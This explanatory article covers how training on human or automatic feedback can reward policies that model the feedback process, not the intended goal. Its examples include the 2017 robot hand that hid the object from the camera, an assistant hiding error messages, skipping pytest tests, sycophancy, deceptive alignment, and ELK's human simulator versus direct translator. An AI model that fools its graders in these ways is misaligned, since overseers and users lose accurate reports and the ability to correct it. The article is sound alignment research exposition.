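# Feedback-consistent counterexamples: when training signals fit both the intended goal and a model of the feedback process

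## What training on feedback teaches and what it leaves open

A feedback-consistent counterexample is, loosely, AI behavior that fits all the feedback developers gave the system but still isn't what they wanted. Such cases arise because developers can rarely write down what they want in a form that a computer can use. Instead, they show the system examples, rate its attempts, or run automatic tests on its output, and an algorithm adjusts the system until the results look good. The *feedback process* is whatever produces those examples, ratings, or test results, whether a person, a program, or both, together with what it can and cannot observe. Giving a rater a second camera, for example, creates a different feedback process.

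### The vocabulary of training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot called Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. Hopper is a single jointed leg in a physics simulator, and it learned the movement without the computer being given a definition of a backflip.

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. Hopper's policy takes in the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and outputs motor forces. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers.

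In the simplest kind of training, people supply *training examples*, cases with the right answer attached, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower the *loss*, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. This doesn't work for a backflip, because nobody can say what the right motor force is at each instant. Reinforcement learning needs only a *reward*, a number for how good the behaviour was, and it shifts the policy towards behaviour that got a higher reward.

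Someone still has to supply the reward. A person could write a formula for it, but OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences* reports that two hours spent writing one for the backflip produced a less elegant flip than training on human feedback did. A person could also score the behavior directly, but the policy needed about 70 hours of simulated experience to learn the backflip, and few people would watch all of that. So the researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgements and supply the reward instead. It learned from comparisons in which a person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.

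Write R(A) for the reward that the model assigns to clip A, added up over the clip. The model then predicts that the person will choose A over B with probability

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If R(A) is 3 and R(B) is 1, the model assigns a probability of about 0.88 to the person choosing A. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, so it is about 0.13 if the person picked A and about 2.13 if the person picked B. Lowering the loss over hundreds of comparisons raises R for the kind of clip that people choose. Because R is learned only from these choices, it is an estimate of what people prefer when they look at clips.

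*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a loop in which the policy acts, people compare clips of what it did, the reward model fits their choices, and the policy changes to collect more predicted reward. For the backflip, the loop needed about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). For language models, the policy writes a text in response to a prompt, and people compare two texts instead of two clips. Developers now also train on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

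*Generalisation* is how a trained network behaves on cases that were not among its examples, and RLHF depends heavily on it. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did. The reward model extrapolated the reward for the rest, and it could be wrong. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the game's true reward.

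### Why examples do not settle a rule

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number is double the last. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its fourth term is 14. The first three numbers therefore aren't enough to choose between the two rules.

A longer list of examples wouldn't settle the rule either. Adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to the doubling rule, 2ⁿ, gives a new rule that fits the first three examples for any number c, because the added part is zero at n = 1, 2 and 3. Its fourth term is 16 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c. Learning that the fourth term is 16 rules out every choice except c = 0, but multiplying the added part by (n − 4) gives infinitely many rules that fit all four examples. More examples rule out more rules, but no finite number of examples leaves only one. People who answer 16 are therefore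 also relying on a preference for simple or familiar rules. Training methods also favor some rules over others, a tendency researchers call *inductive bias*.

Machine learning researchers usually call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for any training procedure that can return many predictors with equally strong results on held-out data (examples set aside for testing). The paper finds such procedures in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, and shows that predictors with equal test results can behave very differently in use. Testing on held-out data does not help much because those examples come from the same source as the training examples, so two rules that agree on one set will tend to agree on the other. *Predicting is not Understanding*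 (2022) accordingly defines underspecification by counting the ways of fitting the data that lead to different predictions outside it.

The rival rule can be about where the data came from. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks that learn to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some of the hospitals that supplied the scans had more pneumonia patients than others, so looking for signs of the hospital helped to match the labels, as did looking for signs of disease. The networks picked up on which hospital a scan came from, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

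### The robot hand of 2017

The best-known example of a policy that satisfied its raters but failed at its task comes from the same blog post as the backflip. Later writers often credit it to the paper, and Casper and colleagues credit it to a 2020 DeepMind article. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people compared clips of its attempts, which showed a flat picture from a single viewpoint. The trained policy moved the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand covered the object and appeared to hold it without actually grasping it.

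OpenAI reported only the outcome, but the training loop suggests how it came about. In some of the early, mostly random movements, the hand would have happened to overlap the ball in the picture. Raters who mistook these for near-grasps would have preferred them, the reward model would have raised its estimate for similar pictures, and the policy would have shifted towards producing more of them. Moving the hand between the camera and the ball is also much easier than grasping the ball.

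What the designers wanted, what the raters saw and what the training rewarded are separate things, and the hand pulls them apart:

| Where the hand is | Wanted: does it hold the object? | Seen: the picture on the screen | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off to one side | No | Hand apart from the object | Low |
| Closed round the object | Yes | Hand on the object | High |
| Between camera and object | No | Hand on the object | High |

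The first two rows alone don't show whether the reward was for holding the object or for appearing to hold it, which is the same ambiguity as in the number sequence. The third row is worse than anything in the number sequence because the feedback did cover a case that separates the two rules, and it favored the wrong rule. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the reward model's preference for hovering.

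This failure differs from the one in Pong, where the reward model had learned too little of the true reward and comparisons gathered throughout training fixed the problem. With the hand, the reward model may well have predicted the raters' judgments correctly, but the raters were mistaken about the hand. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This assumption accounts for slips of attention, but not for a mistake that every careful rater makes in the same direction on the same clip.

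To fix this, OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), lists the hand among some 60 cases of systems that satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended result. It adds that further feedback can correct a policy that exploits an inaccurate reward model. For the hand, that is true only if the further feedback contains information that the earlier feedback lacked, as it did once the lines changed what raters could see.

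The researchers had met a milder form of the same limit in their other robot tasks. The standard scoring of those tasks penalises large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* explains that the team removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. The team similarly instructed raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This instruction is sensible, but it also means that anything the clip does not show cannot directly influence the reward.

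*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Let G be the true worth of a stretch of behaviour. The rater sees only an observation of the behaviour and judges it by G-obs, the average worth of everything she believes could lie behind that observation, so behaviours that look the same always get the same score. Suppose that holding an object is worth 1 and not holding it is worth 0, and that a rater who sees the hand on the object thinks it 90% likely that the hand has a grip. Then a true grasp and an empty hover both get a G-obs of 0.9, although their true worth is 1 and 0. The paper proves that ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average G-obs, assuming that raters' choices follow their beliefs with some noise and that observations have no randomness. Training can therefore favour the hover if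 it is easier to perform, since a policy that fumbles one grasp in three will visibly fail more often than one that only hovers.

In one example, a software assistant tries to install a program, fails, and sends the error messages where the user won't see them. If the user takes a log without errors as a sign of success, training rewards the assistant for hiding the errors.

The hand was controlled by a small network in a simulator, the fix was a few white lines, and nobody was harmed. The gap it exposed remains now that programs do much of the watching. *CriticHack* (2026) studies reward models that score robots from camera images and a written instruction. For a stacking task with three possible arrangements of the objects, it predicted before training which arrangement a reward model called Robometer would misjudge. Training against Robometer then raised the share of stacks with the wrong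 object from 20% to 69%, only in that arrangement. The explanation is similar to the one for the hand. Most failures look like failures and score low, while picking up the wrong object looks like progress. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a general model that takes in images and text as the grader. Until the researchers added their own correction, the predicted reward on a simulated assembly task climbed throughout training, though the robot never completed the task.

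### When the rule is about the feedback

The hand's behaviour can be explained without assuming that its policy represented the camera or the people behind it. A trial-and-error search that stumbled on a high-scoring position would have given the same result, although OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators". Rogero makes the same point about the early cases, in which simple algorithms found such behaviour more or less by accident. But Rogero also cites several reports in which recent language models, in the reasoning they write before answering, explicitly work out how to fool the grader.

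Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had described the possibility in general terms in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Suppose developers want an AI system to tell them what it knows, and they train it on questions that people can answer reliably. Answering honestly fits every training example, but so does predicting how a human would answer. The two policies differ on questions that people could not have answered on their own, which are the questions where people would most want the system's help.

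The rule that continues 2, 4, 8 with 14 is easy to eliminate by revealing that the fourth number is 16. The hospital rule fails as soon as scans arrive from somewhere new. A policy can also fit the feedback by predicting it and acting on the prediction. Such a policy is harder to catch with new examples, because any further feedback is one more thing for it to predict.

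## The counterexample stated exactly

Christiano (2020) introduced the term "instrumental policy" in *Inaccessible Information*, an essay about information that a model may represent but no one can check. He imagined a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Its developers can check the predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. The model may predict well because it represents what Alice is thinking, but developers who ask it "What is Alice thinking?" can't check its answer. Christiano called such information *inaccessible*.

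Developers can still train for these answers indirectly, by rewarding the model for being right where they can check and for being plausible and consistent everywhere else. Christiano worried that a model can meet all these criteria by answering a different question. When asked what Alice is thinking, it predicts which answer its trainers will score highest and gives that one. A model can learn to predict the score even when nobody can check a claim about Alice's thoughts, because the developers calculate the score themselves. This is the *instrumental policy*, which answers correctly only as a means to a good score.

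In the 2021 essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano used the name *naive training strategy* for training a system on questions that people can answer reliably. During this training, the system also learns to do a job, such as making money. Suppose it infers that executives of two companies have been in talks for a month, so it expects a merger and buys a stock. Under the *intended policy*, it tells the developer about the merger and the talks if asked. It has to report what it knows about the world, but it doesn't have to explain why it bought the stock.

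Christiano added that a different loss function would not remove the instrumental policy. If the developers reward answers that a panel finds convincing after an hour's study, instead of answers that match a human's, the instrumental policy predicts what the panel will find convincing. The scorer could also be a program, so the broader name *feedback-modelling policy* fits better.

### The definition

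Let w be a situation, including the question that someone puts to the system. Four things then need names.

- f(w) is the intended answer.
- o(w) is what the feedback process observes of the situation.
- h is the rule by which the feedback process turns an observation into a label, so the label is h(o(w)).
- The agreement set is the set of all situations in which f(w) = h(o(w)).

For the robot hand, w includes the true positions of the hand and the ball, o(w) is the flat picture on the rater's screen, and h is the rater's habit of approving pictures in which the hand covers the ball. The agreement set includes states where the hand holds the ball but excludes those where the hand only hovers in front of the ball.

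The intended policy answers f(w). The feedback-modelling policy answers h(o(w)). Take the loss to be the share of training cases in which a policy's answer differs from the label. Then, for every data set that the feedback process labels,

loss of the feedback-modelling policy = 0,

loss of the intended policy = share of training cases outside the agreement set.

The proof is that the feedback-modelling policy always answers with the label, while the intended policy's answer differs from the label wherever f(w) and h(o(w)) differ. Those are the situations outside the agreement set.

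If the labels contain no errors, the two policies tie at zero and the data give no reason to prefer either. If the labels contain errors, the feedback-modelling policy does better. The two equations hold for data sets of any size, so the intended policy never does better than the feedback-modelling one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same two cases for a system that answers questions about a video, and remarks that predicting the human is in a sense the correct way to produce the labels, since a human produced them.

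Real raters are less regular than h and may answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose a rater who sees a certain picture answers "yes" nine times in ten. If the tenth answer is a random slip, no policy can do better on average than predicting "yes", which is wrong one time in ten. The intended policy does just as well when "yes" is the truth, but disagrees with the rater nine times in ten when it isn't. Random variation therefore raises both losses without reversing their order, although the intended policy might come out ahead by luck in a small data set. Random slips alone give the feedback-modelling policy no advantage. It gains one only from errors it can predict from the situation, which is why Christiano's 2021 essay refers to *predictable* errors.

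In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on rewards rather than labels. It takes an action a, and the feedback process observes o(w, a) and assigns a reward r(o(w, a)). The action's true worth is G(w, a). The intended policy picks the action with the highest worth, while the feedback-modelling policy picks the action it predicts will get the highest reward. If those predictions are right, no policy gets more reward than the feedback-modelling policy, and the intended policy gets as much only in situations where the action with the highest worth also gets the highest reward. These situations make up the agreement set for rewards.

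In the reward version, the policy acts, so it can produce a scene that misleads the judge, whereas a policy that answers questions about a fixed scene can only encounter one. The software assistant in the previous section produced such a scene by sending its error messages where the user would not look.

Lang and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their model, in which the policy sees the full state of the world and the rater sees only observations. They contrast this with a rater who sees everything and whose choices follow true worth with some noise. With unlimited comparisons, this rater's choices determine the worth of every course of behaviour up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The agreement set then covers every situation, and the highest-scoring policy is the intended one.

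### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A system has a camera pointed at a shelf and a scale under it, and must answer whether a certain parcel is on the shelf. A judge supplies the labels from the camera's photograph alone. An empty carton of the right size looks just like the parcel in the photograph, so the judge mistakes it for the parcel, but its weight on the scale distinguishes the two.

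The developers train the system on 10,000 scenes. In one version, none of the scenes contains an empty carton and all the labels are right. In another, 200 scenes contain an empty carton and the judge labels each of them "yes". After training, the system receives 1,000 new scenes, 50 of which contain an empty carton.

| | Intended policy | Feedback-modelling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss with no wrong labels | 0% | 0% |
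| Training loss with 200 wrong labels | 2% | 0% |
| New scenes answered truthfully | 1,000 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| New scenes on which the judge agrees | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

If the developers test the trained system by having the same judge mark its answers on the new scenes, the feedback-modelling policy gets a perfect mark and the truthful policy gets 95%. Discarding the scenes where the judge feels unsure would not help, because an empty carton doesn't make her unsure.

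The size of the training advantage depends on the loss. The reward model used logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident disagreement with the labels. If each policy puts 99% probability on its own answer, then with 200 wrong labels the average loss is about 0.10 for the intended policy and 0.01 for the feedback-modelling policy. This tenfold difference favours the feedback-modelling policy more strongly than the 2% in the table suggests.

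If the 200 wrong labels had been random errors spread across the scenes, a policy that predicts the judge would have predicted the right answer on every scene, because she usually writes the right answer. Both policies would then have had a loss of 2%.

### The premises

The argument that developers should worry about such a policy rests on six premises.

1. Each label depends on the situation only through what the feedback process observes, apart from random slips.
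2. The policy has enough input to work out what the feedback process observes.
3. The policy can compute the verdict that the feedback process will reach on that observation.
4. Training compares policies only by how well they fit the labels.
5. The system will meet situations in which the verdict differs from the intended answer.
6. In some of those situations, the system has the information it needs to give the intended answer.

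Premises 1 to 4 establish the mathematical result that some policy fits the training data at least as well as the intended one. Premise 5 adds that the difference between the two policies matters in use. Premise 6 rules out ignorance as the explanation for the wrong answers, so they are failures to report information the model has.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since anything that systematically influences the label counts as part of what the feedback process observes. Premise 2 is an assumption. It often holds because the system has the same video or text as the rater, and more. It fails when the rater has information that the system lacks. Suppose doctors examine patients in person and label their scans, and the system sees only the scans. The policy can't reproduce the doctors' verdicts and can only estimate them. If the doctors are accurate, estimating their verdict from the scan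 is almost the same calculation as estimating the disease from the scan, and the counterexample is much weaker.

Premise 3 can hold to different degrees, and it is where weak and strong systems differ most. Christiano accepted in 2020 that a weak model might do much worse by predicting its score than by answering honestly, because it would predict the score badly. If a policy mispredicts the feedback process on a share e of the training cases, and a share d lies outside the agreement set, the policy has a lower loss than the intended policy only if e is smaller than d. In the parcel example with 200 wrong labels, a policy that mispredicts the judge on 100 scenes has a loss of 1%, compared with 2% for the intended policy. With no wrong labels, the same policy has a higher loss than a perfect intended policy.

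Clean data therefore give the intended policy an advantage over an imperfect feedback-modelling policy. But the comparison overstates this advantage by assuming that the intended policy always has the right answer, when a system that has trouble predicting its judge will often have trouble with the facts too. Christiano expected the feedback-modelling policy to catch up by the time a model reached human-level ability.

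Premise 4 describes the simplest kind of training. Developers can also penalise complicated policies or look at what happens inside the network, and every training method has its own inductive bias. Most proposed remedies use training that doesn't fit this premise, because the premise still holds if only the labels improve.

Premise 6 needs a test, because "the system knows" can mean many things. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if three conditions hold. First, the model must understand the question, and it counts as understanding if it can predict how people would answer a wide range of hypothetical questions about the words. Second, the answer must be clearly wrong about something concrete that people could easily understand, which excludes borderline cases. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. In their view, the best evidence of this is that the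 model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. A system meets the third condition if it predicts that the scale will show the weight of an empty carton but still answers that the parcel is on the shelf.

### What does not follow

This doesn't show that training will find the feedback-modelling policy. On error-free data the two policies have the same loss, so which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues write only that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find" (*gradient descent* is the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers step by step to lower the loss). Even when errors in the data give the feedback-modelling policy the lower loss, other policies can also have a loss of zero. In the parcel example, a policy could memorise the wrong labels for the 200 mislabelled scenes and answer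 truthfully everywhere else, including on all 1,000 new scenes.

Many policies fit the training data, so a sceptic can object that the argument proves too much. One such policy answers truthfully until the first day of 2040 and falsely from then on, and nobody gives up training because of it. The existence of a rival policy therefore shows little by itself. The feedback-modelling policy deserves more attention than the 2040 policy because it uses an ability that a capable system is likely to need anyway, predicting people or programs, and because it gains from errors in the labels, which the 2040 policy does not. These are reasons to take it seriously, but they don't establish how probable it is.

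Christiano and colleagues don't claim to have a probability either. They describe their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it fails. The breaker wins with any plausible case, however unlikely. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for systems at the human level may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The standard is sensible for someone looking for a method that can be trusted at any scale. It is less useful to a company that has to choose this year between several imperfect methods, because they all fail it and the company still doesn't know which is the least bad.

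The argument also doesn't require the system to want to deceive anyone. Christiano wrote that the concept of the instrumental policy makes sense without a definition of alignment or of an optimiser. The equations above support this, because they compare two functions and contain no term for motives. A network that had learned the judge's habits from 10,000 examples would satisfy them.

### Hard cases

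Suppose first that the feedback process is right about every situation. Then f(w) = h(o(w)) for every w, so the intended policy and the feedback-modelling policy are the same function. There is no counterexample, even if the two policies calculate their answers differently.

Even if a grader is right about everything it grades, a model could still go wrong in situations where nobody grades it or where the grading has no consequences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

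When there is no grader, h(o(w)) has no value, so the definition no longer determines what a feedback-modelling policy does. The policy could continue in at least two ways. It might work out what the judge *would* say if she looked at the photograph, in which case it behaves as before and gets 950 of the 1,000 new scenes right. Or it might work out what the judge *will* record, find that she'll record nothing, and have no reason to prefer one answer to another. Both policies fit the training data perfectly, since a judge looked at every training scene. The feedback-modelling policy is therefore a family of policies that agree wherever there is feedback. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), is describing the second kind when it warns that without a grader, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to what its developers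 intend.

For some questions, the rater's feedback is the correct answer. If the question is which of two jokes this rater will find funnier, a policy that predicts the rater's verdict does exactly what the designers want. The same is nearly true of much ordinary work on style and tone. It is not true of whether a joke is original, because a rater who hasn't heard an old joke may judge it original.

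What matters is whether the rater's verdict is right, and that depends only partly on how much she observes. The paper by Lang and colleagues considers a rater who knows exactly which policy is acting, understands the environment perfectly and reasons without error. Even if she observes nothing, her estimate of the policy's value is correct on average, because she can calculate what the policy will achieve. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and her verdict on any single episode could still be wrong. It is much more common for a rater to see everything and still judge wrongly, as when someone reads the whole of a long proof and approves a false step.

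A rater who can say "I can't tell" need not give a wrong label when she knows she is unsure. If the developers drop the scenes where she abstains, the remaining data lie inside the agreement set as long as she is never confidently wrong, and both policies fit them equally well. This is how the naive training strategy is meant to work. If the developers keep "I can't tell" as a label, the feedback-modelling policy learns to say it too, on scenes where the system could have given the answer. That failure is at least visible, which makes it better than a confident "yes". Letting the rater abstain doesn't help with the empty carton, because the judge there doesn't know that she can't tell.

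### How it differs from related failures

Unlike other policies that do well in training for the wrong reason, the feedback-modelling policy changes whenever the feedback changes. Suppose the developers in the parcel example start giving the judge the reading from the scale. The intended policy answers as it did before. The feedback-modelling policy now predicts a judge with a scale, so it stops calling empty cartons parcels, but it will answer "yes" for a carton containing a brick of the right weight. In symbols, the developers have replaced o and h with a new observation o′ and a new rule h′, and the policy that answers h′(o′(w)) has zero loss on the new labels.

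A policy can model the feedback process in two ways. The network may contain a fixed copy of the old judge, who has no scale. It will then get the relabelled cartons wrong, and further training will penalise those errors. Or the network may work out afresh which labels the current feedback process will give, in which case training will not penalise it on the new labels. Every feedback process has a fixed copy that fits it perfectly, but after a change of judge, only the policy that works out the labels afresh will still fit without retraining, provided that it learns of the change.

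*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour later. In the standard example, which Højmark and colleagues take from 2022 papers by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, developers reward a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learns to run to the right, whether or not the coin is there. Because its rule is fixed, levels with the coin somewhere else are enough to show the error and train against it. Højmark and colleagues point out that this standard remedy may fail against a policy that anticipates the grader. When the coin moves, such a policy predicts that going to the coin will be rewarded and goes there, so training has no error to correct. The policy has still misgeneralised in a broad sense, because it learned to seek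 the grader's approval, which happened to match the intended goal in training.

Reward hacking can be just as rigid. Programmers who use the Python testing tool pytest can mark a test to be skipped, and a language model may learn to add the mark to every difficult test. Højmark and colleagues use this as their example of a model that hacks its reward out of habit, without reasoning about how it is scored. If the developers start counting skipped tests as failures, the habit no longer earns reward, while a feedback-modelling policy stops skipping tests and looks for something else the checker accepts. A policy can also model the grader closely and never do anything improper, because it expects the grader to notice.

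Højmark and colleagues use the word *reward-seeking* only for a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They exclude an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and crash into targets for points without finishing the race. Like the boat agent, the 2017 robot hand is a feedback-consistent counterexample in the loose sense, but it isn't known to be a feedback-modelling policy.

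*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. The term describes the behaviour without specifying its cause. A model may agree with users out of habit, because past raters tended to prefer agreement, or because it predicts that the current rater will. If the developers bring in raters who penalise flattery, the habit persists until training removes it, whereas a policy that models the feedback stops flattering as soon as it learns of the new raters. The user and the grader can also be different parties with different wishes. A policy that predicts a strict grader will contradict the user, which is not sycophantic behaviour.

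In a March 2026 post, OpenAI gave the name *metagaming* to reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The name comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that her character couldn't have. In one of OpenAI's examples, from late in the training of its reasoning model o3, the model had been told not to use code for intermediate steps. It first wrote that there was no penalty because nobody could know, then reasoned that its overseers would see the code, and decided to comply. Such reasoning may be mistaken or have no effect on what the model does. A model can consider what the grader would like and then do something else for reasons of its own. It can also follow a grader that the task itself describes, which isn't metagaming because that grader is part of the story. OpenAI adds that when metagaming leads to a wrong answer in training,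 a model may find it easier to adjust its expectation of what the task rewards than to change its motives. A model that makes this adjustment is the policy that works things out afresh, updating its h.

A *deceptively aligned* model has some other goal and behaves well in training so that its developers will not modify it or take away its influence. While it thinks the developers are watching and can still act, it predicts what they will approve and does that, so it follows a feedback-modelling policy in training. But a model can follow such a policy without being deceptively aligned. Christiano often had in mind a model that pursues a low loss for its own sake, with no further plan. If the developers lost the power to correct the system, a model that values approval for its own sake might go on seeking it, while a deceptively aligned one would no longer have a reason to. Højmark and colleagues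 do not distinguish between the two while oversight is in place, because both adapt their behaviour to what they believe the grader rewards.

Real systems needn't fall entirely on one side of these distinctions. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that relies on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders in agentic tasks (where it takes a series of actions on its own) built like its training environments. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and as a property of a model on a particular kind of input.

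## Question answering: the honest reporter and the simulated human judge

The parcel system in the previous section only answered questions about a shelf. Christiano and colleagues wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment. In the paper's system, a second component chooses actions based on the answers, so wrong answers lead to wrong actions. *Latent knowledge* is information that a trained model uses but does not output.

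### The SmartVault

The paper's example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has a camera, many other sensors, and devices such as locks and shutters that can stop even sophisticated thieves when operated in the right combination. The owner doesn't know the right combinations, so she has an AI system operate the devices.

The system's core is the *predictor*, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings, much as the reward model did for Hopper's backflip. A search program then runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating. People can rate the videos even when they can't follow the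 actions, because they only need to see whether the diamond is still there at the end.

However, a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or plays an old recording to the camera, can produce a video that looks as good as one from a plan that stops the thief. The owner could add cameras that watch each other, or send a visitor to check. The authors think several independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might defeat all the sensors at once, and in the worst case it would incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself. They also think it is dangerous for an owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

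Their alternative is to get the missing information from the predictor. If the vault tampers with the camera, the predictor can forecast the resulting footage correctly only if something in its internal calculations represents the tampering. The authors therefore add a *reporter*, a second output branch that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Given a truthful "no", the owner could reject a plan even if she didn't understand how it worked.

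Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) later built something similar for language models. They trained a decoder, itself a language model, on another model's internal activations paired with questions and answers about them. They used the decoder, among other things, to uncover hidden instructions governing the other model's behaviour.

The reporter also needs training examples. Developers can't reliably label the complicated plans, because people misjudge them, but they can let a weak AI operate the vault instead. A person can then work out everything that happened from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes interfere with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. This is Christiano's naive training strategy again, and developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly on easy scenes will also do so on hard ones.

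### Inference in a Bayes net

To see whether that hope is justified, the authors assume a simple design in which the predictor makes its forecasts with a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a table of each variable's probabilities given the variables that point to it. In a very small net, "the thief takes the diamond" and "the camera is playing a recording" would both have arrows to "the camera shows a diamond".

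Following the arrows forwards is easy. If the thief takes the diamond and the camera is working normally, the camera shows an empty pedestal. *Inference* also works backwards, from the footage to its possible causes, by weighing every combination that could have produced it. In a large net this can take an enormous amount of computation.

The predictor's variables may be as coarse as "the diamond is in the room" or as fine as the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the actions and the footage so far as given and computes probabilities for the other variables, including future footage. The authors assume that the people who label the scenes also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables.

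Suppose a thief has entered the vault, and one plan plays an old recording of the diamond to the camera but does nothing to stop him. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The predictor has a variable for whether the recording is playing, and assigns probability 1 to it. The camera will therefore show a diamond whatever the thief does, so the footage is no evidence about whether the diamond is safe. Because the thief is skilled, the predictor assigns only a 3% chance to the diamond staying safe.

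A person who watches the predicted video can't follow the action list, and nothing in it makes her think of a recording. Before she sees the outcome, she gives the diamond an even chance. If the diamond is safe, she expects the camera to show it. If the thief has taken it, she allows a 1% chance that the camera shows a diamond anyway. After seeing the diamond on the video, she puts the chance that it is safe at

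0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

The same rule with the predictor's numbers gives

0.03 × 1 / (0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 1) = 0.03.

Both calculations are correct given their inputs. The person's more hopeful starting point explains only part of the gap. If she had also started at 3%, the video would still have raised her estimate to about 76%, because she thinks a diamond on the screen is very unlikely after a theft.

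### Two reporters that fit the same scenes

The *direct translator* is the reporter that the developers want. It computes the value of each variable in the person's net from the predictor's variables. For example, the person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then picks the person's value that covers that location. Once it has filled in the person's variables, it answers from the ones she would use herself. For the recording plan, it answers that the diamond has a 3% chance of being safe.

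The *human simulator* copies only three things from the predictor: the footage so far, the actions and the predicted footage. It then makes the person's inference from them and gives her answer, 99%. In the notation of the previous section, the direct translator answers f(w) and the human simulator answers h(o(w)), where o(w) is the footage and the actions, and h is the person's inference. The predictor's variable for the recording affects the human simulator's answer only through the footage.

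The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training scenes. If a thief throws a cloth over the lens in full view and walks off with the diamond, a person can tell what happened, so both report the theft. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the two reporters.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for lay readers, describes a language model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks for a superintelligent insight, the model replies that his outgroup causes all problems, and he is delighted.

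The description of the direct translator assumes that the right functions exist. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify these functions in general, or even say why they should exist. Their intuition is that both nets make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so it should be possible to translate from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the person's net.

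They also give a case where the translation is exact. It is set in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change from step to step by fixed rules. People in this imaginary universe see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. From these counts they infer objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid.

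Each kind of object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells, so the direct translator can be a short program. To answer whether there is a D at a certain place and time, it adds up the probabilities of all histories in which the D pattern appears there. The human simulator, also a short program, reduces each history to block counts and calculates what people would infer from them. Many arrangements of cells give the same counts, so the human simulator can report a D where the predictor assigns almost no probability to the D pattern.

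### Choosing plans by the reporter's answer

Suppose the search ranks plans by the reporter's probability that the diamond is safe. Besides the recording plan, the options include one that drops a steel shutter and leaves the camera alone. Under this plan, the predictor's probability that the diamond stays safe is 90%. The camera will show the diamond if it is safe and an empty pedestal if it is gone. The person can't follow this plan's actions either, so she again starts from an even chance and answers 99% if she sees the diamond and 0% if she sees the empty pedestal. Averaged over the predicted videos, the human simulator's answer is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

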